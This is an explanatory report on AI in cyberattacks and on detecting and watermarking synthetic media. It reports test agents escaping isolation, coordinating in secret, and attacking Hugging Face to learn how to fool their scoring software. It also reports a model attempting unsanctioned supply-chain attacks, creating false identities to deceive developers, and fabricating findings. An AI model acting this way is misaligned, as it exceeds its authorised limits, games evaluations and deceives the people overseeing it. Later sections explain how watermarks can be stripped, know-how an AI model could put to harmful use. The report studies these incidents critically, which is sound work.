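Once inside a network, an attacker has to work out what it contains, find passwords or other credentials that open more of it, and recognise the data worth taking. Much of this is slow reading and sorting, which suits a language model well. Models also write malicious programs. Bengio and colleagues mention experimental malware that contacts an AI service while running to request new code for evading antivirus software. The malware can no longer get this code if the company behind the service closes the attacker's account.

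The evidence that AI helps attackers is weaker for these later stages than for phishing. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI had very likely contributed to the growth of phishing between 2024 and 2025, but had played only a limited part in the growth of data theft and ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's files and demand payment. They noted, however, that some attackers would probably not have launched their attacks without AI. Underground markets sell ready-made AI tools to people with little skill, so AI may help some beginners a great deal even if its average effect is small.

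### An espionage campaign run mostly by an agent

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the most detailed account of a model working through all the stages of a cyberattack. In September 2025 the company found that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that "a handful" of the intrusions had succeeded.

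The operators had built software that broke each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude, after misleading the model about the purpose of the work. Claude mapped the targets' networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen credentials and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. It mostly used ordinary, publicly available security-testing tools. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

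People still chose the targets and decided when to move from reconnaissance to attack, whether to use stolen credentials and which data to take. In one example in the report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a way in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes deciding what to keep.

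There are good reasons to be cautious about this account. Anthropic names no victims and publishes none of the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other investigators could look for in their own records. It also does not explain exactly how it arrived at the figure of 80% to 90%. If it counted actions, the human share would look tiny because software can send several requests a second, even though a single human approval can matter more than a large number of automated scans.

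Claude also made the operation harder in some ways. It overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, reporting credentials that did not work and "discoveries" that were public information. Someone had to check its claims, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Even if every figure is right, the report is much better evidence that Claude automated the group's work than that it gave the group new capabilities. A well-funded state group could presumably have broken into a handful of organisations without Claude, though perhaps not while targeting 30 at once.

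Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it sells models to defenders and argues in the report that they need them. Sceptics accused it of exaggerating again in 2026, over its Claude Mythos Preview model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that they pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a fair objection to treating Mythos Preview as unique, but it gives little reassurance about what such models can do.

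### Attacks on test networks

Outside tests are a better check on ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks for a model to attack from start to finish. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the first two. One simulates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete, and the other simulates an industrial control system and takes seven. AISI reports results for both in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and for a harder range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

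| Range | Network | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small company, weakly defended | Claude Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Stronger security controls, no planted way in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra every completed run, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

No model had completed the cyber range The Last Ones before April 2026. By December, two could reliably complete a harder range whose designers had not deliberately left a route to follow. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

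Part of the reason for such sudden jumps is arithmetic. If an attack has n steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, then

chance of completing the attack = pⁿ

In a 32-step attack, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 3% of its attempts. At 95% it will finish 19%, and at 99% it will finish 72%. A modest improvement on single steps can therefore take a model from almost never finishing to usually finishing. The formula underestimates the success rate of real agents, because they can often retry a failed step, but retrying takes computing power. This is consistent with another finding from the first two ranges, that each doubling of the computing a model used during an attack added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off.

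Results on shorter tests are similar. AISI measures the length of cyber tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human, much as METR does for software, but it requires an 80% success rate instead of 50% and sets a fixed computing limit. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, the length was 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend by so much that the tests could no longer measure them properly. The longest task in the set would take an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that would take more than eight.

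### Why tests run ahead of crime

Even if a model can take over a company's network for $50, nobody had seen a rise in attacks by September 2026 comparable to the record rate at which software makers were repairing flaws, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). On 3 November, the centre's head warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in attacks in the coming months, as reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

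Three weeks later the centre said that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were using agent software designed for security testing. One such program was reportedly used to attack the European Commission. But the NCSC added that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The changes were in speed, scale, persistence and cost. In the terms used above, this is mostly automation, though it may still provide uplift by allowing more attacks. A rise in attacks that use AI is not necessarily a rise in attacks overall, since some attackers will have switched methods.

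Test results and threat reports differ partly because tests measure what a model can do when skilled researchers try to get the most out of it, while threat reports cover only what attackers chose to do and somebody noticed.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test. A criminal using the public version has to get past them and risks losing the account. The alternative is an open-weight model, which no company monitors but which is usually less capable. In AISI's 2025 evaluations, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the leading ones at cyber tasks. The gap has since narrowed, though that finding predates the jump made by Mythos Preview. Even so, the NCSC partly blames the recent rise on "cheap, capable open models", along with illegal resellers of access to commercial ones.

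Test networks are also easier to attack than well-defended real ones. On the first two ranges, the model started with a foothold inside the network, and nobody was trying to stop it. The Zero Energy range had stronger controls but still no security team, and Thesis9 adds that a set-up error gave the model a head start. A security team could make a large difference. If each step of a 32-step attack had a 5% chance of alerting a defender, even a model that never made a mistake would have only a 19% chance of finishing unnoticed. But many real organisations have no one watching at night either, so the tests are probably a fair guide to attacks on them.

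Finally, many criminals don't need the best models. They can still break in through old software flaws and reused passwords, and a gang that already makes money this way has little reason to experiment. As with voice-cloning fraud, criminals also have to turn the break-in into money, and a more capable hacking agent does little to help with that. These reasons explain a delay better than a permanent gap, because models improve every few months and the cheaper ones follow, while many organisations take years to replace old software.

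### The attack on Hugging Face

In the first well-documented attack that AI agents ran from beginning to end, no one had planned a crime. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced that intruders had reached some of its internal datasets and credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system" and said the company did not know which model was behind it. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the intrusion a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own.

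OpenAI had been testing several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Each exercise required an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters, known as a flag, to prove it had succeeded. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the set included 198 exercises that no model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. Agents stuck on these found ways to communicate with one another and get online.

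The evaluator METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These agents could already produce the flags by cheating, but they had concluded that the scoring software would also check how they got them, so they attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how to fool the software. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

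METR had good access to the evidence, including about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, but its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read the records, and covered only an agreed period and list of questions. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions.

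The incident shows the difference between two kinds of autonomy that usually go together, choosing the steps of an attack and choosing its target. In the espionage campaign, Claude chose many of the steps, but people chose the targets and approved the attacks. In this incident, OpenAI's agents also chose the target. Uplift is hard to apply here because there was no attacker whose abilities the model increased.

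What happened probably doesn't count as "misuse" either. In the sense Brundage and colleagues studied, misuse requires someone to deliberately try to undermine another person's security. OpenAI's staff told the agents to hack, but only into the software in the exercises. OpenAI describes the result as dangerous actions "that no human directed", and METR's findings support this.

OpenAI deserves serious criticism for negligence. It gave capable hacking agents fewer safeguards than its public products have. One of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know what this meant. Stretching the word "misuse" to cover any careless use of a dangerous tool would put a company that failed to contain its own test in the same category as a spy agency that sets out to rob its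 targets.

The harm was an accident in the sense that nobody intended it, but ordinary software accidents happen when a program does its job badly. These agents were very good at hacking but attacked the wrong target. Many of them wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted, "This is arguably unauthorized," and continued. They acted more like a student who breaks into the examiner's office to find out how the paper will be marked. Researchers call this kind of failure misalignment, meaning that a system pursues something other than what its developers or users want.

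The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Anthropic responded to the espionage campaign by closing the operators' accounts, but OpenAI had no malicious customer to ban, so it had to isolate its test systems better, restrict internet access and watch the agents' reasoning more closely. Safeguards against misuse also hindered the victim, Hugging Face. When its staff asked commercial models to analyse the record of the attack, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code, so the staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead.

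At first, it made little difference to Hugging Face whether a criminal or a runaway test was responsible, since it had to close the same security holes and replace the same credentials either way. The ability is dual-use in both cases, because an agent that can break into a company without being told to can also do so on somebody's orders.

Some cases will fall in between. If a criminal tells an agent to make money by any means and the agent picks a company to rob, that is still misuse, because the criminal accepted that somebody would become a victim. A developer who runs a powerful agent behind weak barriers, knowing that similar agents have escaped before, does not want to harm anyone but knowingly takes that risk. This second case is realistic, since Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly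 by simple means such as reusing exposed credentials.

Newer models may be more likely to attempt cyberattacks without authorisation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which the model was asked only to complete a cyber exercise. GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people's systems depend on, more often than two earlier OpenAI models. It also created false identities to deceive developers. AISI used another model to simulate the scenario and turned off the filters meant to block such behaviour, so the results don't show how often the public version would attempt these attacks.

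## Detecting fabricated media and text

A detector is a program that estimates whether a machine made a piece of media or text. Journalists use detectors to check suspicious recordings, and universities use them to look for essays that students did not write. People are poor at spotting the newest fakes, so it matters whether detectors do better.

### How a detector learns

To train a detector, developers collect examples they know are real or fake. A neural network gives each one a score between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the network until fakes score high and real items score low. The developers then choose a threshold, often 0.5, and the program flags anything that scores above it. Training doesn't specify which differences between the two groups matter, so the network may rely on irrelevant ones, such as how heavily the files are compressed.

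A useful trace of a face swap is the edge where the software blends the new face into the original frame. *Attribution-Guided Multimodal Deepfake Detection via Cross-Modal Forensic Fingerprints* (Ahmad, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a detector that examines 16 frames of a video along with its soundtrack. It responded most strongly to the corners of the mouth, the outlines of the eyes and the chin, where blending faults are common. A detector can also check whether the lips match the sound. In a genuine recording, the mouth movements on screen produce the speech, but a forger's software often changes only the video or only the audio.

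Other traces are invisible to the eye. Many image generators first produce a compressed version of a picture and then expand it to full size, which can leave faint, regular patterns in the fine detail. Software can find these patterns by breaking the picture down into frequencies, much as it would a sound. Miyachi and Uys (2026) report a result that fits this explanation in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*. Their company BitMind's detector identified images from 18 of 21 generators almost perfectly but did much worse on one called Hourglass, which produces pixels directly. They add that the pattern isn't consistent, because the detector easily caught some other generators that also lack the expansion step.

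Language models tend to choose likely words, so some detectors of machine-written text use a language model to calculate how predictable each word is from the words before it. They flag text that is too predictable overall. Commercial products mostly use trained networks instead. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), the company Pangram trains its network on human texts alongside machine-written ones that closely match them. This should make it harder for the network to rely on differences in subject matter.

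### Measuring the errors

A detector's true positive rate is the share of fakes it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of genuine items it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging an item raises both rates, so a single pair of rates describes a detector at only one threshold.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine item, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

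A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that the developers chose a sensible threshold, and plain accuracy misleads when one kind of item greatly outnumbers the other.

### From the laboratory to real use

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes during 2024. They tested nine open-source detectors, each designed for one kind of media. The detectors had AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00 on the academic collections their developers had used, but only between 0.43 and 0.63 on the new material.

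Chandra and colleagues report an average fall of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, though their listed results for the three video detectors imply about 41%. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so a fall of this size removes most of a detector's ability to tell real from fake. The best commercial products did better, with accuracies of 78% for video, 89% for audio and 82% for images. The audio figure is probably too high, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings.

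The test was hard because people mostly submitted items they could not judge themselves. The researchers estimated that trained analysts would be right at least 90% of the time, but analysts could look up a clip's original source, while the detectors had only the file. Retraining the best open-source video detector on part of the new collection raised its score from 0.63 to 0.82, which suggests that outdated training examples caused much of the failure.

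Ahmad and colleagues found the same weakness in their own detector. Its AUROC was 0.998 on fakes from the three generators it had trained on, but only 0.57 on higher-quality face swaps from a generator outside its training data. It caught 7% of those fakes and accepted 99% of the genuine videos, though the 99% is less impressive because the training data included genuine videos from the same collection. A detector that fails this way gives false reassurance because it passes new kinds of fakes as real.

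Detectors sometimes work on fakes from generators they were not trained on. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) took a general-purpose video model not trained to spot fakes, left it unchanged, and added a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's outputs. They trained the classifier on fakes from only one generator, yet its average AUROC across 31 generators was 0.885, compared with 0.898 for the best specialised detector on that benchmark. Its score for individual generators ranged from 0.63 to 1.00, however, so a detector with a good average can still nearly fail on a popular tool.

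Pagon and colleagues conclude that high benchmark scores may have little to do with recognizing signs of forgery. The detectors can still expose a fake by picking up a general difference between real and generated video, but that gives little reason to expect the same difference in the next generator's videos.

### The strongest systems in 2026

*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi et al., 2026) compared 36 image detectors on 100 deliberately difficult pictures, 79 of them fake. The table shows the five commercial products, the two best general-purpose AI models and the highest-ranked open-source detector, each at its default threshold.

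| Detector | Type | Fakes caught | Genuine images flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Commercial | 98.7% | 14.3% | 0.98 |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 83.5% | 9.5% | 0.89 |
| TruthScan | Commercial | 35.4% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Hive | Commercial | 30.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
| Sightengine | Commercial | 25.3% | 0% | 0.70 |
| Gemini | General-purpose | 51.9% | 4.8% | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General-purpose | 35.4% | 0% | 0.79 |
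| ntire2026_deepfake | Open-source | 54.4% | 19.0% | 0.75 |

TruthScan and Hive usually gave fakes higher scores than genuine images, but their thresholds were set so high that they missed about two-thirds of the fakes. The false positive figures are very rough because the test included only 21 genuine images. A detector that wrongly flags one genuine image in ten would have about an 11% chance of flagging none of the 21.

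BitMind's detector is among the strongest in published tests. On *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, its AUROC was 0.915 for images and 0.822 for video, about level with the best commercial product in the original study on images and slightly ahead on video. But when Miyachi and Uys set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine items, it caught 58% of the fake images and 24% of the fake videos. On GenImage, an older laboratory collection, it caught 99.9% of the fakes at the same setting. Miyachi and Uys were testing their own company's product, so the low detection rates are more credible than the usual marketing claims.

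BitMind keeps its detector current through a competition that rewards people for building detectors and for producing fakes that fool them. The April 2026 version caught 92% of the images and 80% of the videos that competitors generated more than two months later. This is encouraging, but the test contained no genuine images or videos, so it didn't measure how often the detector mistakes real media for fakes.

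Text detectors perform much better. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested them on 36,427 documents from 24 collections. Pangram's latest detector caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 human texts in English. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task, also caught 97% and wrongly flagged one human text. One of the researchers works for Pangram, though the company hardly benefits from a finding that a chatbot can match its product.

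### When fakes are rare

Like a human viewer, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if nearly everything it checks is genuine. Suppose a platform receives a million uploads, of which 1% are fake, and its detector is right 90% of the time on both kinds. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 fakes. It also flags 99,000 of the 990,000 genuine uploads, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. In general,

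share of flags that are correct = TPR × b / [TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b)]

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and b is the share of uploads that are fake. The next table applies the formula to the same million uploads.

| Detector | TPR | FPR | Fakes flagged | Genuine items flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 10% | 9,000 | 99,000 | 8% |
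| BitMind, video | 24% | 1% | 2,400 | 9,900 | 20% |
| BitMind, images | 58% | 1% | 5,800 | 9,900 | 37% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, text | 97% | 0.01% | 9,700 | 99 | 99% |

These are illustrations, since no platform's uploads closely resemble a test collection, but they show why the false positive rate matters so much when fakes are rare. BitMind's video detector misses three-quarters of the fakes, yet its flags are more than twice as likely to be correct as those of the detector that catches 90%.

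If 8% of a detector's flags are correct, its usefulness depends on what happens to the flagged items. A platform that automatically deleted them all would remove 11 genuine uploads for every fake. If it sent them to human reviewers, the reviewers would find one fake in every 12 items, compared with one in 100 without the detector. The same detector's flags would be right 90% of the time for a fact-checker who receives only suspicious clips, if half of those clips are fake.

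### A theoretical limit

Better engineering may not be enough if generators come to imitate people closely. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that every detector obeys

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much machine and human text differ. A machine's text and a person's text may have different chances of belonging to a given set, such as all texts containing a certain phrase. TV is the largest such difference across all possible sets. It is 0 if machines and people write each text equally often, and 1 if they never write the same text.

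The formula holds because the texts a detector flags form a set, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. The best possible ROC curve therefore starts at a height of TV and rises in step with the false positive rate until it reaches 1. The area under that curve is the right-hand side of the formula. At TV = 0.2, the maximum area is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, and a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of machine-written ones.

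The theorem doesn't determine how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that it would shrink as models improved, and found that it did across four sizes of GPT-2, but they had to reduce the vocabulary to five symbols to make the calculation possible. Recent results suggest that the distance is still large for ordinary chatbot text. Because the gap between the two rates can't exceed TV, Gemini 4 Carbon's 97% and 0.01% imply a TV of about 0.97 or more on the texts in that test. The distance is probably large because companies train chatbots to give helpful answers, which leaves them with a recognisable style. A developer who tried to imitate human writing could presumably reduce the distance, while adding a watermark would increase it.

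Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the theorem but point out that investigators often have more than one text. With n independent texts from one source, the total variation distance between what a machine and a person would produce approaches 1 exponentially as n grows. The number of texts needed is roughly proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single text, so halving that distance quadruples the number needed.

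Suppose a weak detector flags 60% of machine-written posts and 40% of human ones. A single flag is weak evidence that a post is machine-written. Over 100 posts, however, a machine-run account would receive about 60 flags and a person's about 40. An investigator who used 50 flags as the cutoff would misjudge about 2% of accounts of either kind.

Combining evidence from many posts works for a social media account with a long history, the example Chakraborty and colleagues give. It doesn't help a teacher with one essay or a journalist with one leaked recording, although a long text provides more evidence than a short one. It is also less useful if a person writes some of an account's posts and generates the rest. If an operator spreads posts across thousands of accounts, investigators must work out which accounts belong together before they can combine the evidence.

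### False accusations

Mistakes by text detectors can be especially harmful because teachers and editors use the detectors to judge individuals. In May 2026 critics accused a writer of using AI for a story entered in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The magazine *Granta*, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine. The accusation was not upheld, and the story won the overall prize. Desai and colleagues think *Granta* was only a few months early in asking a chatbot, since the best ones now match specialised detectors.

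Small differences in false positive rates matter when a detector checks many texts. If a university checks 50,000 honest essays a year, a rate of 0.01% leads to five false accusations and a rate of 1% leads to 500. Small tests cannot distinguish between such rates. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), the detectors Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.5%, which would lead to 750 false accusations a year at the same university.

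The false positive rate also depends on which labels count as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very few false positives when only GPTZero's "AI" label for a whole essay counts, but a rate about ten times higher when "mixed" and low-confidence labels count too. Results also vary between detectors. Of 500 newspaper articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled AI-written, GPTZero labelled 108 human-written, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025).

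Error rates are harder to establish for recent writing because nobody can be sure which texts humans wrote. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram and GPTZero on 642 abstracts of academic papers. Neither flagged any of the 306 from 2013 to 2015. Among those from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%. Pangram flagged 27% of the recent theology abstracts but only 2% of the chemistry ones, which Karr and colleagues treat as a sign that detectors work unevenly across subjects. But Pangram flagged no theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so theologians may have been using AI more than chemists in the later period.

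Karr and colleagues' more worrying result concerns people who use AI to improve their own prose. They had a model rewrite each original abstract, and Pangram then flagged 80% of the recent ones and GPTZero 49%. They treat this as a stand-in for the help that many universities allow, which is a stretch, because they asked for a rewrite rather than grammar corrections. The flags were correct in that a machine had chosen many of the words. But it would be unjust for a university to permit such help and then treat a flag as proof that the student did not do the thinking.

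After Karr and colleagues ran the machine-written abstracts through software sold to disguise AI text, both detectors missed more than 96% of them. A university that relies only on detector scores could therefore punish students who use AI openly while missing those who hide it.

Chatbots can at least give reasons for their verdicts, which an accused writer could dispute, but a plausible reason may be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a human must have written a text because it contained a date from before chatbots existed. When it used this argument about human work that AI had rewritten, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%.

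Karr and colleagues recommend looking at a student's drafts, revision history and explanation of the work before imposing a penalty. These are better evidence of who did the thinking than a score based on the finished wording, though a student who wrote an essay in one sitting may have few drafts.

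## Proving where media came from: watermarks and signed records

Watermarks and signed records provide evidence of where media came from. Companies add them when they generate, record or edit a file, rather than searching the finished file for accidental traces. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in the content itself. A content credential is a cryptographically signed record of a file's history that accompanies the file.

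Someone who sees a suspicious clip may want to know whether a machine made it, who made it, and whether what it shows is true. These are separate questions. The slowed-down video of Nancy Pelosi was misleading even though it came from a real camera, and an AI-generated animation of a beating heart can be accurate.

| Technique | Did a machine make it? | Who made it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
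| Detector | An estimate | At best, a guess at the generator | No help |
| Watermark | Good evidence that a model produced or edited it | The company behind the model, not the user | No help |
| Content credential | Yes, if the signer recorded this honestly | The signer, often a company or device | No help, unless viewers trust the signer |

### How content credentials work

The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). When a photojournalist takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, the camera runs the picture through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of fixed length. The same file always produces the same string, but changing a single pixel produces a different one, and finding a second file with the same string is practically impossible.

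The camera puts this hash into a record, along with details of when and how it took the picture. It then signs the record with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but they can't use that key to forge one. An altered picture no longer matches the hash, and the signature check fails if somebody alters the record.

When an editor crops the picture, the editing software checks the camera's record and lists the original as an "ingredient" of the new version. It notes the crop, hashes the new version and signs a new record that contains the old one. A reader's software can later recalculate the hash of the published picture, check the signature and check whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers. The published file usually doesn't contain the uncropped picture, so the reader's software can't repeat the check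 on the original, and the reader has to rely on the editing software's check.

C2PA's *Content Credentials* bases trust on the signer's identity and signing key, so anyone who stole a camera maker's key could presumably sign fakes. The core standard does not require the photographer's name, which protects someone who films police violence but also means that a valid signature may identify only a device or a program.

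A valid record also does not prove that a picture shows what it seems to show. If someone photographs a screen displaying a deepfake, the camera will correctly sign a real photograph of a screen. The hash, signature and time will all pass the check, but a viewer may mistake the picture for a photograph of the event itself. A camera that also measured distances might expose the trick, because a screen is flat.

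More often, the record gets lost. The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight major social platforms, and all of them stripped out its record, according to the AI Incident Database. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that cropping a video or saving it to a laptop before uploading it could also remove the record. The picture looks the same afterwards, but checking software finds no record, just as it would find none in a photograph from an old camera.

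C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record online and find it using a watermark in the picture or a "fingerprint", a short description of the picture's appearance that still matches after small changes to the picture. This works only if somebody stored the copy and the platform or viewer looks for it.

### Hiding a mark in the choice of words

Text copied into an email loses any record stored in its original file, so a watermark has to be in the words themselves. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described a simple way to do this. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before the model chooses each token, the software uses the previous one to set a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list". The same previous token always gives the same lists.

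The software then raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount. In the main test, this multiplied the odds of a green token over a red one by about 7.4. If a green word and a red word were equally likely, the green word's chance rises from 50% to 88%. If a red word had a 99.9% chance, such as "Obama" after "Barack", that chance falls only to 99.3%. The watermark therefore mainly affects choices where either word would do.

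To check a text, someone who knows the rule recreates the lists and counts the green tokens:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. A person who doesn't know the lists will use about γT green tokens. The z-score is how many standard deviations g is above γT.

Suppose a text has 200 words, each a single token, and half the vocabulary is green. A human writer would use about 100 green words. If the text has 130, z is 30 divided by 7.07, or about 4.2. Text without a watermark would score above 4 only about 3 times in 100,000. With that cutoff, Kirchenbauer and colleagues caught 98.4% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens. They mostly missed passages where the model had little choice of words, such as text it had memorised.

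A watermark is much easier to detect in a longer text. If 65% of the words are green, as in the example, z is only 2.1 for a 50-word text but 8.5 for an 800-word one. Light editing does little to hide the watermark in a long text. In a stricter version of the scheme that allows only green tokens, an attacker who knew the rule and changed 200 of 1,000 tokens would still leave a z-score of about 6.3.

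The main advantage of a watermark over an ordinary detector is that its false positive rate can be calculated, rather than estimated from whichever human texts the developers tested. A university that checked 50,000 human-written essays would expect one or two false alarms. The calculation can fail for repetitive writing, because the same pair of words always gets the same colour, but the checker can avoid this by counting each pair once.

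A correct watermark match can still mislead. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release drafted by people could carry an AI mark because they had Claude tidy or translate it. For a teacher or editor, this is probably a bigger problem than chance matches.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, an open-source method from Google DeepMind, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026). It uses a secret key to run a "tournament" between plausible next words, instead of using green lists.

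Outsiders can't easily confirm that a company marks its text. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to find Claude's watermark without the key by sending Claude thousands of carefully designed prompts. A published test found nothing in ten set-ups, although Anthropic states that the tested model marks its text. A redesigned test found an unusual pattern of word choices in Claude Fable 5.1 and none in two models that Anthropic had not yet marked.

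But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and did so unevenly. This broke a condition Desyatirikov had set in advance, so the verdict was "inconclusive". When Anthropic later marked the other two models' output, one of them developed a similar pattern. That makes a watermark the most likely explanation, but it doesn't help anyone judge a particular essay. Doing so requires Anthropic's own detector, which, according to the company's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, is open only to eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media, researchers and schools, and to some business customers.

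### Marks in images and video

Image watermarks work the same way, using pixels instead of words. Software changes pixels across the whole picture too slightly to notice, and a trained network looks for the pattern. United Nations University says Google's SynthID is used on text, photos, audio and video, and Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026) reports that OpenAI also uses it for images. A watermark can survive when a platform strips the signed record from a file, so companies often use both.

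*OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards on likeness & teens* (Mitchell, 2026) describes visible, moving watermarks with the creator's name on many Sora videos, along with content credentials and an internal search tool for tracing clips back to Sora.

### Removing marks and forging them

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes weak watermarks, which survive only a specified set of changes, from strong ones, which an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove without noticeably damaging the content. It proves that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker can tell whether a changed version is as good as the original and can make small random changes that often preserve quality. The proof also assumes that repeating these changes can lead to almost any other good answer.

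The attacker keeps changing the marked answer and rejects any change that lowers its quality. Marked answers must be a small share of all good answers, since otherwise the detector would wrongly flag many human ones, so after enough changes the result is very unlikely to carry the mark. The attacker doesn't need the secret key, or even to know which watermarking method the company used.

The proof assumes that the attacker will accept any altered version of similar quality, even if its content changes. This may be true of a student, whose altered essay can make a different argument as long as it earns the same grade. But a forger who needs a particular politician to say a particular sentence has fewer acceptable versions, so the second assumption is less likely to hold.

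The attack worked on three text watermarks, including the green-list scheme, whose average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6. GPT-4, as judge, only slightly preferred the original texts to the altered ones. But that comparison covered only texts from which the attack had removed the mark, so it doesn't show how often the attack failed.

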